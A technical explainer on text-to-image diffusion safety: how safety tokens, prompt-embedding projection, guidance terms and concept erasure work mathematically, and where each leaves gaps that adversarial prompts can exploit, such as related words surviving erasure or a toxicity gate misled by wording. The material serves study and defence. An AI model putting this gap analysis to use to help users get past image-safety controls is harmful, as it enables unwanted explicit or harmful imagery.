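# Can a user's prompt override safety conditioning in text-to-image diffusion models?

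## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safety controls can act

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The best-known is Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 with its code and weights (the numbers a network learns in training) open to anyone, and researchers have done most of their safety work on it. It learned from more than two billion captioned images scraped from the web, and its makers kept those that the dataset's annotators had flagged as inappropriate, which affects what it generates. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 prompts from real users, a test set now known as I2P, and found that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images even for some prompts that looked harmless.

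A company that offers a text-to-image model to the public can hold back unsafe content in several ways. An inexpensive one is to add a safety token to every prompt. The token is a learned vector, invisible to the user, that steers the image away from unsafe content. If the user's words steer toward that content, they conflict with the token, since both enter the model by the same route and shape the same image. The question is which has the stronger effect.

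### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion follows a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Their main aim was to avoid the heavy computation of denoising images pixel by pixel. They first trained a network to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder to turn latents back into pixels. All the denoising happens on the latent, which in Stable Diffusion is a 64 by 64 grid for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

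The prompt goes through two conversions before it affects that grid. First, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The text encoder, the network that produces the vectors the image model reads, then processes these vectors together, so its output for one token also reflects other tokens. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

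The denoiser is the next component. In training, it receives a caption and the latent of a real image mixed with a known amount of noise, and it learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise to remove, and the sampling program subtracts some of it. Rombach and colleagues give 25 to 1,000 steps as the usual range for diffusion models. The decoder then turns the finished latent into the picture in a single pass.

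The text acts at every one of those steps, through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ holds one query vector for each location in the image grid, $K$ and $V$ hold one key and one value vector for each text token, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each location matches each token. The softmax turns each location's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the value vectors. Because the sum is fixed, more attention on one token, whether a safety token or one the user typed, leaves less for all the others. The denoiser does this at several scales. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists cross-attention layers at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8.

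Layers of the denoiser other than cross-attention also contribute content. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention, which they call the "gateway to the prompt", depended on that word. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed car features in both cases. A concept can therefore appear in a picture without being named in the prompt, which fits what Schramowski and colleagues saw with their harmless-looking prompts.

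Before subtracting the predicted noise, the sampling program applies classifier-free guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this method. During training, engineers drop the caption at random (a tenth of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4), so the same network also learns to predict noise without a prompt. At generation time, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The difference between them shows how the prompt changes the prediction, and the program amplifies that change by multiplying the difference by the guidance scale, *s*. Schramowski and colleagues put typical values of *s* at up to 20. A higher scale produces images that follow the prompt more closely and vary less. A safety token added to the prompt contributes to the prediction made with the prompt, so guidance amplifies its effect along with that of the user's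 words.

### Where a safeguard can act

A provider can step in at almost any point along this route.

The earliest place a safety control can act is the prompt itself. A prompt filter checks the text against a list of banned words or runs a classifier over it, and some systems have a language model rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. If the text passes, the provider can add a safety token to the row of vectors before the text encoder processes it. This adds almost no time: *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 1.39 seconds per image with the token and 1.38 without. A provider can also edit the text's vectors directly. SAFREE projects the vectors of harmful tokens at right angles to a "toxic subspace", which removes the part of each vector that points towards unsafe content, as described in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in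 Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026).

Within the denoising loop, the guidance step is the natural place for a safety control to act. Safe Latent Diffusion has the denoiser make a third prediction at each step, conditioned on text that lists unsafe subjects such as violence and nudity, and steers the image away from that prediction. A negative prompt, which is text naming what the image should avoid, is a simpler method that works in a similar way.

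The provider can also change the model. Concept erasure alters the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. Retraining on cleaner data has a similar aim but is slower. The makers of Stable Diffusion tried it for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and checked the results with a nudity detector. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 produced 417, so filtering the data removed a little under half of them.

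The last control is the image checker, a classifier that runs on finished images and withholds any it labels unsafe. Stable Diffusion shipped with one.

*Safety conditioning* refers to controls that give the model a safety signal as input at generation time without changing its weights. These controls are the safety token, the edited text embedding, the guidance term, and the related negative prompt. Concept erasure and retraining are weight-level controls, as are methods that change the weights of the text encoder but not the denoiser, even though their effect appears in the text vectors. Prompt filters and image checkers are in neither group because they operate outside the model, controlling only which prompts go in and which images come out.

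The literature does not always divide safety controls this way, which can mislead readers comparing papers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) group guidance methods and weight editing as "internal safeguards". Yuan and colleagues put filters, guidance and their own token under "content moderation" and reserve "model alignment" for changes to the weights. Kil and colleagues separate training-based from training-free methods, which is the closest of the three to the division by weights.

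### No separate channel for the provider

Chatbots have a system prompt, a standing instruction from the provider that the language model reads alongside the user's input. Image models like Stable Diffusion have no equivalent and, as Yuan and colleagues put it, "treat all textual input as user-generated content". PromptGuard adds a learned token intended to act as an "implicit system prompt".

The text encoder takes in a single sequence of vectors, with no record of who supplied each one. Training would not have taught the model to rank them either, because it used captions, in which no part is meant to overrule another. A safety token therefore works as extra description rather than as an order, and its effect on the image depends on how strong its influence is relative to the rest of the text.

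A guidance term is a partial exception. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a separate prediction for its unsafe text, which the user cannot edit. But each step still combines the safety guidance and the prompt guidance in one sum. The method also compares the predictions for the user's prompt and the unsafe text to decide where in the latent to apply the safety guidance, so the user's wording still affects the safeguard.

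### Who is attacking

An adversarial prompt is one that someone writes, or optimises by computer, to produce content that a safeguard is meant to suppress. How much such a prompt can achieve depends a good deal on the resources its author has.

The weakest attacker can only send prompts to a hosted service and see the images it returns. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this the black-box setting in *Responsible Diffusion* and describe it as the hardest for the attacker and the most realistic.

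A better-informed attacker knows which defence the provider uses and designs the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. (Wei and colleagues' middle category, the "gray-box" attacker, has a different advantage, which is being able to see the half-finished images between denoising steps.) Knowledge of the defence is often easy to get because researchers publish their defences in detail. Access to the target also matters less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues describe several methods that develop prompts on an open copy of Stable Diffusion and then try them on a closed service.

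An attacker who has the model's weights and runs it on their own machine doesn't need to outweigh a safety token, because they can leave it out. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about guidance methods, and Gandikota and colleagues make it about image checkers. Safeguards can also be missing without malicious intent. When Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on lexica.art with examples that Stable Diffusion's checker was known to withhold, the site produced the images, apparently without any restriction.

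A user who runs the model can simply drop a safety token, which was the original argument for changing the weights instead. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent their erasure. That claim was too strong, since *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports bringing erased concepts back with a little further training. But that training still takes work, while dropping a token takes none. The question of whether a prompt can override safety conditioning therefore only really arises when the provider runs the model and the user does not.

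### How researchers score the outcome

Tests of safeguards often report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts whose images a detector judges to contain the suppressed content. The unsafe ratio is the share of all generated images that a safety classifier labels unsafe, whether or not the prompts were adversarial. Lower values are better for the defender, but both figures depend on image-recognition software that can make mistakes.

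For nudity, the most common target, that software is usually NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers use different score thresholds and count different body parts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed body part that scores above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 but includes feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach could count as a failure. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only genitals, the anus and female breasts.

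The choice of detector can affect the measured results more than the safeguard under test does. *TEA* (2026) compared two detectors on images that FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model, had generated from a public set of adversarial prompts with no erasure applied. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge images against a written safety policy, flagged 11.50%. The paper also shows images of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs that NudeNet still counted as successful attacks after erasure. *VisualErase* (2026) had the same problem and combined both detectors into a stricter rule. On 83 hand-labelled images, the rule found 15 of the 19 that showed nudity and raised no false alarms, but its thresholds were set using those same images, so it may do worse on others.

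NudeNet also errs in the other direction. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) manually reviewed 1,800 detections and found both missed nudity and false alarms. In response to such errors, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) adds a multimodal language model as a second judge. Because of these errors, attack success rates of 10% in one paper and 20% in another may not reflect a real difference. Comparisons are fairer when the same paper scores both methods with the same detector at the same threshold. Yuan and colleagues used a different classifier that also covers violent, political and disturbing images. They concede that it may introduce minor errors but report that a manual check supported their ranking of defences.

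Kil and colleagues found that binary detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe, so a method that ruins the image can also score well on safety. This is why papers report image quality alongside safety. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, with higher values for better matches. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.30 becomes 30. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network extracts features from both sets, and FID uses their means and covariances to measure the distance between the two distributions, so lower is better. Neither metric needs a threshold, but the meaning of a CLIP score depends on the prompts used. Defence papers compute it on harmless prompts, where a high score means the safeguard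 has left ordinary use intact, while attack papers may compute it against the harmful request, where a high score means the attack worked.

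## How safety tokens are trained and how concepts are erased from weights

To steer a text-to-image model away from nudity, a developer needs a measurable difference between nude and clothed images. The model's denoiser provides one because it predicts different noise when the prompt changes. PromptGuard and PromptSafe use these differences to train a safety token without changing the model, while ESD and AdvUnlearn use them to change the model's weights. SAFREE and UCE need no training because they calculate their changes with linear algebra on text vectors.

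In the formulas below, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ is the noise that a model with weights $\theta$ predicts for the latent $z_t$ at step $t$, given the text $c$. The empty prompt is $\varnothing$, the original weights are $\theta_0$, and $\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between predictions $a$ and $b$.

### PromptGuard: a token trained on image pairs

PromptGuard builds on textual inversion, which adds a new "word" to a frozen model by adjusting only that word's vector. Yuan and colleagues train a separate vector for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing content) because they expected a single vector to work poorly for all four.

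The training data for unsafe content consists of image pairs. The unsafe prompts come from an earlier research dataset, a web scraper and GPT-4o mini, and the model to be protected generates an image for each. SDEdit, an editing method, then makes a safer version of every image by partly covering it in noise and denoising it under a different prompt. For sexual images that prompt is always "Fully dressed person, safe for work". For the other categories, GPT-4o rewrites the original prompt. Ideally the two images differ only in the unsafe part, so that training doesn't also push the token to change the background. A separate benign set covers six everyday subjects, including food, landscapes and people.

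During training, the vector sits after the prompt's own token vectors, and the text encoder processes the whole row. Everything except the vector stays frozen. For benign prompts, the loss is the ordinary one from diffusion training:

$$L_b=\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t^{\mathrm{ben}},c_b)-\epsilon^{\mathrm{ben}}\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t^{\mathrm{ben}}$ is the latent of a benign image with noise added, $\epsilon^{\mathrm{ben}}$ is that noise, and $c_b$ is the encoded prompt with the token attached. Keeping $L_b$ small means that the model can still draw ordinary things when the token is present. For unsafe prompts, the loss has two parts:

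$$L_m=-\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t^{\mathrm{org}},c_m)-\epsilon^{\mathrm{org}}\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t^{\mathrm{tgt}},c_m)-\epsilon^{\mathrm{tgt}}\rVert^2$$

The label "org" marks the original unsafe image, "tgt" marks its safer edit, and $c_m$ is the encoded unsafe prompt with the token attached. Because of the minus sign, minimising $L_m$ makes the denoiser worse at recovering the unsafe image, while the second part makes it better at recovering the safe one. (The paper prints both losses as plain differences summed over steps, without the squares. The squared form is standard in diffusion training and fits the authors' description in words.)

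The training weight $\lambda$ balances the pull towards the safe image against the push away from the unsafe one. At 0.2, the pull counts four times as much as the push, and above 0.5 the push counts for more. Yuan and colleagues list a value for each vector: 0.4 for sexual and violent content, 0.2 for political and 0.5 for disturbing. They trained each vector for 1,000 steps, except the one for disturbing content, which they trained for 500.

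A prediction can always get worse, so the first part of $L_m$ can keep falling as long as changes to the vector make the prediction worse. The fixed number of training steps limits how far it falls, as does the frozen model, whose predictions a single vector can change only so much.

At generation time, the provider joins all four vectors and adds them to the end of every prompt, including harmless ones. Each vector is trained separately, which Yuan and colleagues present as an advantage because covering a new category, such as self-harm, takes only one more vector. They credit the text encoder, which blends the vectors' meanings with each other but also with the user's words.

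Yuan and colleagues use the term "adversarial training" for mixing benign examples into PromptGuard's training data. This could mislead, because the term usually means training against attacks, and PromptGuard's training includes none. Its unsafe prompts are plainly worded ones that a person or a language model might write.

### PromptSafe: text pairs and an adjustable token

In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a safety token but objected to PromptGuard's use of image pairs, which take a lot of resources to make, and to its fixed token strength, which can spoil harmless pictures.

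Jing and colleagues train on pairs of text prompts, without images. GPT-4o rewrites each unsafe prompt into a safe one that keeps as much of the meaning as possible. They keep a pair if the CLIP similarity between the two prompts is at least 0.7 and the image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from the rewrite passes a safety checker. This left 572 pairs. They report that their whole dataset takes up 298 kilobytes, compared with 1,096 megabytes for PromptGuard's.

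Without images, there is no "correct" noise to compare with, so the method compares predictions with one another. All of them start from random noise. Let $\epsilon^m$ be the prediction for an unsafe prompt, $\epsilon^s$ the prediction for its safe rewrite, and $\tilde\epsilon^m$ and $\tilde\epsilon^s$ the predictions for the same two prompts with the token in front. The safety part is a triplet loss, so called because it compares three things:

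$$L_{\mathrm{tri}}=\max\left(0,\ \lVert\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^s\rVert^2-\lVert\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^m\rVert^2+M\right)$$

The loss falls as the token moves the unsafe prompt's prediction towards the safe rewrite's prediction and away from its own original one. Once the prediction is closer to the safe one than to the original by the margin $M$, the loss is zero and training stops pushing it, whereas in PromptGuard the push never stops. If the safe and original unsafe predictions are less than $M$ apart in squared distance, some loss remains even when the prediction matches the safe one exactly, so training pushes it past that point.

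A second part protects harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ balances the two:

$$L_{\mathrm{bgn}}=\lVert\tilde\epsilon^s-\epsilon^s\rVert^2,\qquad L=\lambda L_{\mathrm{tri}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\mathrm{bgn}}$$

PromptSafe and PromptGuard both use a weight called $\lambda$, but it balances different goals in each. PromptGuard's $\lambda$ balances avoiding the unsafe image against reproducing the safe one, and its benign loss has no weight of its own. In PromptSafe, $\lambda$ weighs safety directly against leaving harmless prompts unaffected. A value of 0.7, which Jing and colleagues used with 500 training steps, therefore does not mean the same thing in both papers.

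The "harmless" prompts in $L_{\mathrm{bgn}}$ are all rewrites of unsafe ones. Nothing in the loss covers a prompt about a kitchen or a dog, and this is one reason the method needs its other component, the gate. The gate is a small classifier on top of CLIP that estimates how toxic a prompt is, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The provider multiplies the token's vector $v^*$ by that number:

$$v'=g\,v^*$$

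A clearly unsafe prompt gets the token at nearly full strength, and a harmless one gets almost none. The paper lists its training labels as 0 for toxic and 1 for benign, which would instead weaken the token for toxic prompts. This looks like a mistake, since the reported scores are high for malicious prompts. As with PromptGuard, there is one vector per category and all four are added to every prompt, but here they go at the front.

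It is harder to tell whether the vector enters before or after the text encoder. The introduction describes soft prompts inserted into the "token embedding sequence", and the training formulas attach the token to the prompt and then encode the result. Both descriptions put it before the encoder, as in PromptGuard. The formula for generation is different:

$$\mathcal{E}'(P)=[\,v';\ \mathcal{E}(P)\,]$$

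In the paper, $\mathcal{E}(P)$ is the encoder's output, so this formula attaches the vector after encoding. The vector's length doesn't show whether this is right, because the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses vectors of 768 numbers for both input and output. Training a vector in one place and using it in another would be strange, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise. It seems somewhat more likely that the vector enters before the encoder, because the method closely follows PromptGuard, but the paper supports either reading.

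This difference matters for overrides because a vector that enters before the encoder can alter the vectors of the user's own words, while one that enters afterwards leaves them unchanged and can only compete with them for attention in the denoiser. A gate value of zero does not remove the token completely in either case. An all-zero vector would still occupy a position in the sequence if it entered before the encoder, and would still take a share of the softmax, while adding nothing to the image, if it entered afterwards.

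### SAFREE: removing a direction from the prompt

Where a safety token adds something to the prompt, SAFREE takes something away. The method by Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, starts with a list of phrases for the unwanted concept. The list for nudity has 17, among them "Nudity" and "Erotic Art". (It also has "Sexual Orientation", which isn't unsafe content at all.) The phrases' text vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$, and every combination of those columns together makes up the "toxic subspace". The matrix

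$$P_C=C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

picks out the part of any vector that lies in that subspace, and $I-P_C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, picks out the rest.

SAFREE then looks for the words responsible. For each token $i$ in the user's prompt, it averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures the length of the part outside the subspace:

$$d_i=\lVert(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert$$

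If leaving out a token moves the average further from the toxic subspace, that token was pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags a token when its $d_i$ is more than 1% above the mean for the others, and replaces its vector $p_i$ with

$$p_i^{\mathrm{proj}}=P_I(I-P_C)\,p_i$$

where $P_I$ projects onto the space that the prompt's own averaged vectors span. Yoon and colleagues include this last step because deleting a word or swapping in a random one damages the rest of the picture. It has a side effect, though. Projecting back into the prompt's space can restore some of what $I-P_C$ took out, because the two spaces are not generally at right angles. The final vector therefore points less towards the unsafe phrases but may still point towards them a little.

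The filtered text doesn't apply throughout generation either. The number of denoising steps that use it is

$$t'=10\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(1-\cos(p,\,p^{\mathrm{proj}})\right)$$

so a prompt that the projection changes a lot gets more filtered steps. The range is narrow. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which puts $t'$ between 5 and about 9. When Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran SAFREE with this setting, they used 50 denoising steps, so the denoiser would have read the user's original text for about 40 of them. The reasoning behind the schedule is that some steps contribute more to unsafe content than others. SAFREE also has a second component that acts inside the denoiser, where it weakens image features linked to the flagged words.

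### ESD: steering away, written into the weights

Gandikota and colleagues published ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) in 2023, and much of the later work on erasure starts from it. Its aim is a model that produces an image less often the more strongly the original model would associate that image with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(z)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(z)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid z)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the erasure counts. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid z)$, which the model doesn't compute, with the probabilities of the image with and without the concept. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of such a log-probability. The aim therefore becomes a target for the noise:

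$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\ \leftarrow\ \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Classifier-free guidance multiplies the same bracketed difference by the guidance scale, but here the difference has a minus sign. With $\eta=1$, the target is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the normal prompted prediction is, but in the opposite direction.

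Training needs only the concept's name. In each update, the model being edited partly denoises a latent with the concept as its prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two predictions for that latent, one with the concept and one without, and the target is calculated from both. Training minimises the squared distance between the edited model's prediction and this target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with a batch size of one.

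The effect of erasure depends on which weights training changes. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the model, and mostly affects prompts that name the concept. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends it for artists' styles, so that erasing Van Gogh leaves other painters' styles intact. The paper recommends ESD-u for nudity because it trains the other layers and acts on the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it.

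ESD's loss is still widely used. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes it as the main erasure term in many fine-tuning methods, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline. *Haste Makes Waste?* also suggests that the loss is likely to work less well on newer models that need only a few denoising steps. These models learn to reproduce guided images in one pass, so their prediction with a prompt already contains the guidance. According to the paper, the difference in the bracket may then no longer give a clean direction for erasing.

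### UCE: a direct edit of cross-attention

Each cross-attention layer turns text vectors into keys and values by multiplying them by two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit those matrices directly, in under a minute and without training. UCE, as they named the method, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

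$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum maps each edited concept's text vector $c_i$ to a new output $v_i^*$. The second keeps the outputs for the preserved concepts unchanged. When the edit erases an artist's style, $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a neutral word such as "art". When it erases nudity, $v_i^*$ is the output for an empty prompt, so the word "nudity" has about the same effect as typing nothing.

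Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W=\left(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_jc_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The same formula applies to the keys and the values. The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed concepts point in enough different directions, and later versions add a small term that guarantees an inverse. One of these, *Empty SPACE* (2026), repeats the edit in rounds and produces a matrix with many zeros. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections.

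### AdvUnlearn: training against attacks

ESD and UCE edit the model for the words that the developer supplies, but a user can choose others. AdvUnlearn, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore puts an attacker inside the training loop. The approach comes from image classification, where developers have long trained classifiers on deliberately misleading pictures. The objective has two levels:

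$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\rVert^2\qquad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\ \mathrm{near}\ c_e}\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

The inner level, on the right, searches for an altered prompt $c^*$ close to the erased concept $c_e$. Its loss, $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$, is small when the edited model, given the altered prompt, predicts what the original model would have predicted for the concept. The outer level applies the ESD loss to that altered prompt instead of the plain word. The two levels alternate for 1,000 rounds, so each new search runs against a model already trained on the prompts found by earlier searches.

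Erasing a concept this aggressively damages ordinary images, so the term with $\gamma$ keeps the model's predictions close to the original's on 243 simple prompts of the form "a photo of" some object, from which a language model has removed any related to the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

AdvUnlearn also changes the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone, whereas earlier erasure methods mostly changed the denoiser. The encoder has fewer parameters, and a developer can plug the edited copy into other models that use the same encoder. Training is slow because of the search. At 78.57 seconds a round on one graphics card, 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours, and a version with a one-step search cuts that to a little over three hours. *TEA*, from 2026, also edits only the text encoder but avoids the search. It trains a second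 network to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones by their text vectors, and adjusts the encoder until that network can no longer tell them apart.

### VisualErase: a 2026 successor

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, argues that the earlier methods mainly change which images the model associates with which words. A model may no longer connect "nudity" with nude pictures but still be able to draw them. VisualErase therefore trains on image pairs similar to PromptGuard's, in which a source image shows the concept and an edited version shows the same scene without it. For nudity, it used 109 pairs in which an editing model had added clothing. Unlike PromptGuard, it changes the model's weights instead of training a token.

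Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to the source latent $z^{\mathrm{src}}$, giving $z_t^{\mathrm{src}}=\alpha_t z^{\mathrm{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise at step $t$. The target is whatever prediction would make the denoiser arrive at the counterpart $z^{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of the source:

$$\epsilon_t^{\mathrm{redir}}=\frac{z_t^{\mathrm{src}}-\alpha_t z^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\left(z^{\mathrm{src}}-z^{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

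The right-hand form, which follows by substitution, shows that the target is the ordinary noise where the two latents agree. Where they differ, the target also includes the unsafe content as additional noise for the denoiser to remove. This trains the model toward a specific image, whereas ESD's target gives it a direction to move away from.

The model must match that target twice, once with the source image's prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt. A third term keeps predictions for the counterpart images close to the original model's:

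$$L=\tfrac12\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\mathrm{src}},c)-\epsilon_t^{\mathrm{redir}}\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\mathrm{src}},\varnothing)-\epsilon_t^{\mathrm{redir}}\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\mathrm{ref}},c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t^{\mathrm{ref}},c_r)\rVert^2$$

In the last term, $c_r$ is either the prompt or the empty prompt, chosen at random. The paper uses weights of one half for styles and celebrities. VisualErase differs from ESD mainly in the empty-prompt term, since ESD's loss constrains predictions only when the prompt contains the concept. VisualErase also does not search for attack prompts.

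### What each method leaves in place

Safety tokens leave the most for a prompt to exploit, because the model can still produce anything it could before. Neither PromptGuard nor PromptSafe trains its token vectors on adversarial prompts. PromptSafe also sets the token's strength with a gate that estimates harm from the user's prompt alone. If the wording leads the gate to score an unsafe prompt as harmless, the token is weak for that prompt, however well it was trained.

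SAFREE leaves unflagged words unchanged, and it flags only tokens that stand out from the others in the same prompt. It may flag nothing when the unsafe meaning comes from the sentence as a whole and no single word contributes much more than the rest. Its subspace also covers only what the listed phrases cover.

For UCE, the algebra shows what survives. If $S$ is the second bracket in the solution above, before inversion, then the change in the layer's output for any text vector $x$ is

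$$(W-W^{\mathrm{old}})\,x=\sum_{c_i\in E}\left(v_i^*-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i\right)\left(c_i^\top S^{-1}x\right)$$

The last factor is a kind of similarity between the user's text and the erased phrase. Text close to the phrase gets the full edit, while text for which the factor is near zero keeps its original keys and values, even if it describes the same thing. The edit also leaves all the other layers of the denoiser unchanged, including the self-attention layers that can contribute a concept the prompt never names.

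ESD changes more of the denoiser but trains on a single phrase. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a model's noise predictions before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, while those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less. The researchers suggest that "nudity" lies to one side of a cluster of related meanings, so pushing the model away from it leaves much of the cluster in place. Shin and colleagues say, more generally, that erased models may stop responding to the explicit words but still respond to other text vectors that represent the same content.

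AdvUnlearn covers more wordings, but only those near the ones its search found. It edits only the text encoder, so the original denoiser still contains every concept. To bypass the protection, a user has to find a prompt that the edited encoder still turns into vectors the denoiser will draw as nudity.

VisualErase changes the denoiser's behaviour both with and without text, which leaves less of the erased concept for a prompt to recover. For nudity, though, it updates only a tenth of the weights outside cross-attention, chosen by how strongly they affect the loss. The text encoder and cross-attention layers are unchanged, so the denoiser still receives the full meaning of a prompt for nudity. Whether it then generates something else depends on how well its training on 109 images generalizes to different scenes.

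## What the guidance equations imply about strength

A provider who finds that unsafe images still get through may want to strengthen the safeguard. With safety conditioning, that means changing how the sampling program combines the denoiser's predictions at each step. The combinations are short sums, so a reader can work out much of the effect of extra strength by hand.

The rules below use up to three predictions, all for the same latent at the same step: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the empty prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the user's prompt and $\epsilon_n$ for a negative prompt. The result, $\hat\epsilon$, is the prediction that the sampler acts on. In this notation, classifier-free guidance is

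$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the sampler uses $\epsilon_p$ unchanged, and above 1 it moves past $\epsilon_p$, further from $\epsilon_\varnothing$. Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)\epsilon_p-w\epsilon_\varnothing$, so $w=6.5$ in their notation is a guidance scale of $s=7.5$ here.

### A safety token has no scale of its own

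Since Yuan and colleagues encode PromptGuard's token together with the user's words, the denoiser makes a single prediction for both. If $v$ is the token, guidance becomes

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_{p+v}-\epsilon_\varnothing)=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s(\epsilon_{p+v}-\epsilon_p)$$

The second form, which only adds and subtracts $\epsilon_p$, separates the effect of the user's words (the first difference) from the change that the token makes (the second). The same $s$ multiplies both. Suppose the words add 1 unit of unsafe content and the token removes 0.6. The remaining 0.4 becomes 3 at $s=7.5$ and 8 at $s=20$. If the token removes 1.2, the results are −1.5 and −4. Raising $s$ increases the magnitude of the result in both cases but doesn't change its sign, which depends on whether the words add more unsafe content than the token removes.

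Probabilities give another view of this. Guidance with scale $s$ roughly amounts to sampling from $p(z)\,p(c\mid z)^s$, where $p(z)$ is how likely an image is without a prompt and $p(c\mid z)$ is how well the text $c$, token included, fits it. Imagine a safe image that is 100 times as likely as an unsafe one without a prompt, and a text that fits the unsafe image twice as well. At $s=1$ the safe image is still 50 times as likely. At $s=7.5$ the factor of two has become $2^{7.5}$, or about 181, and the unsafe image is ahead. At $s=20$ it is ahead by about 10,000 to one. (This is only a rough guide. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two network predictions isn't in general the gradient of any real classifier.)

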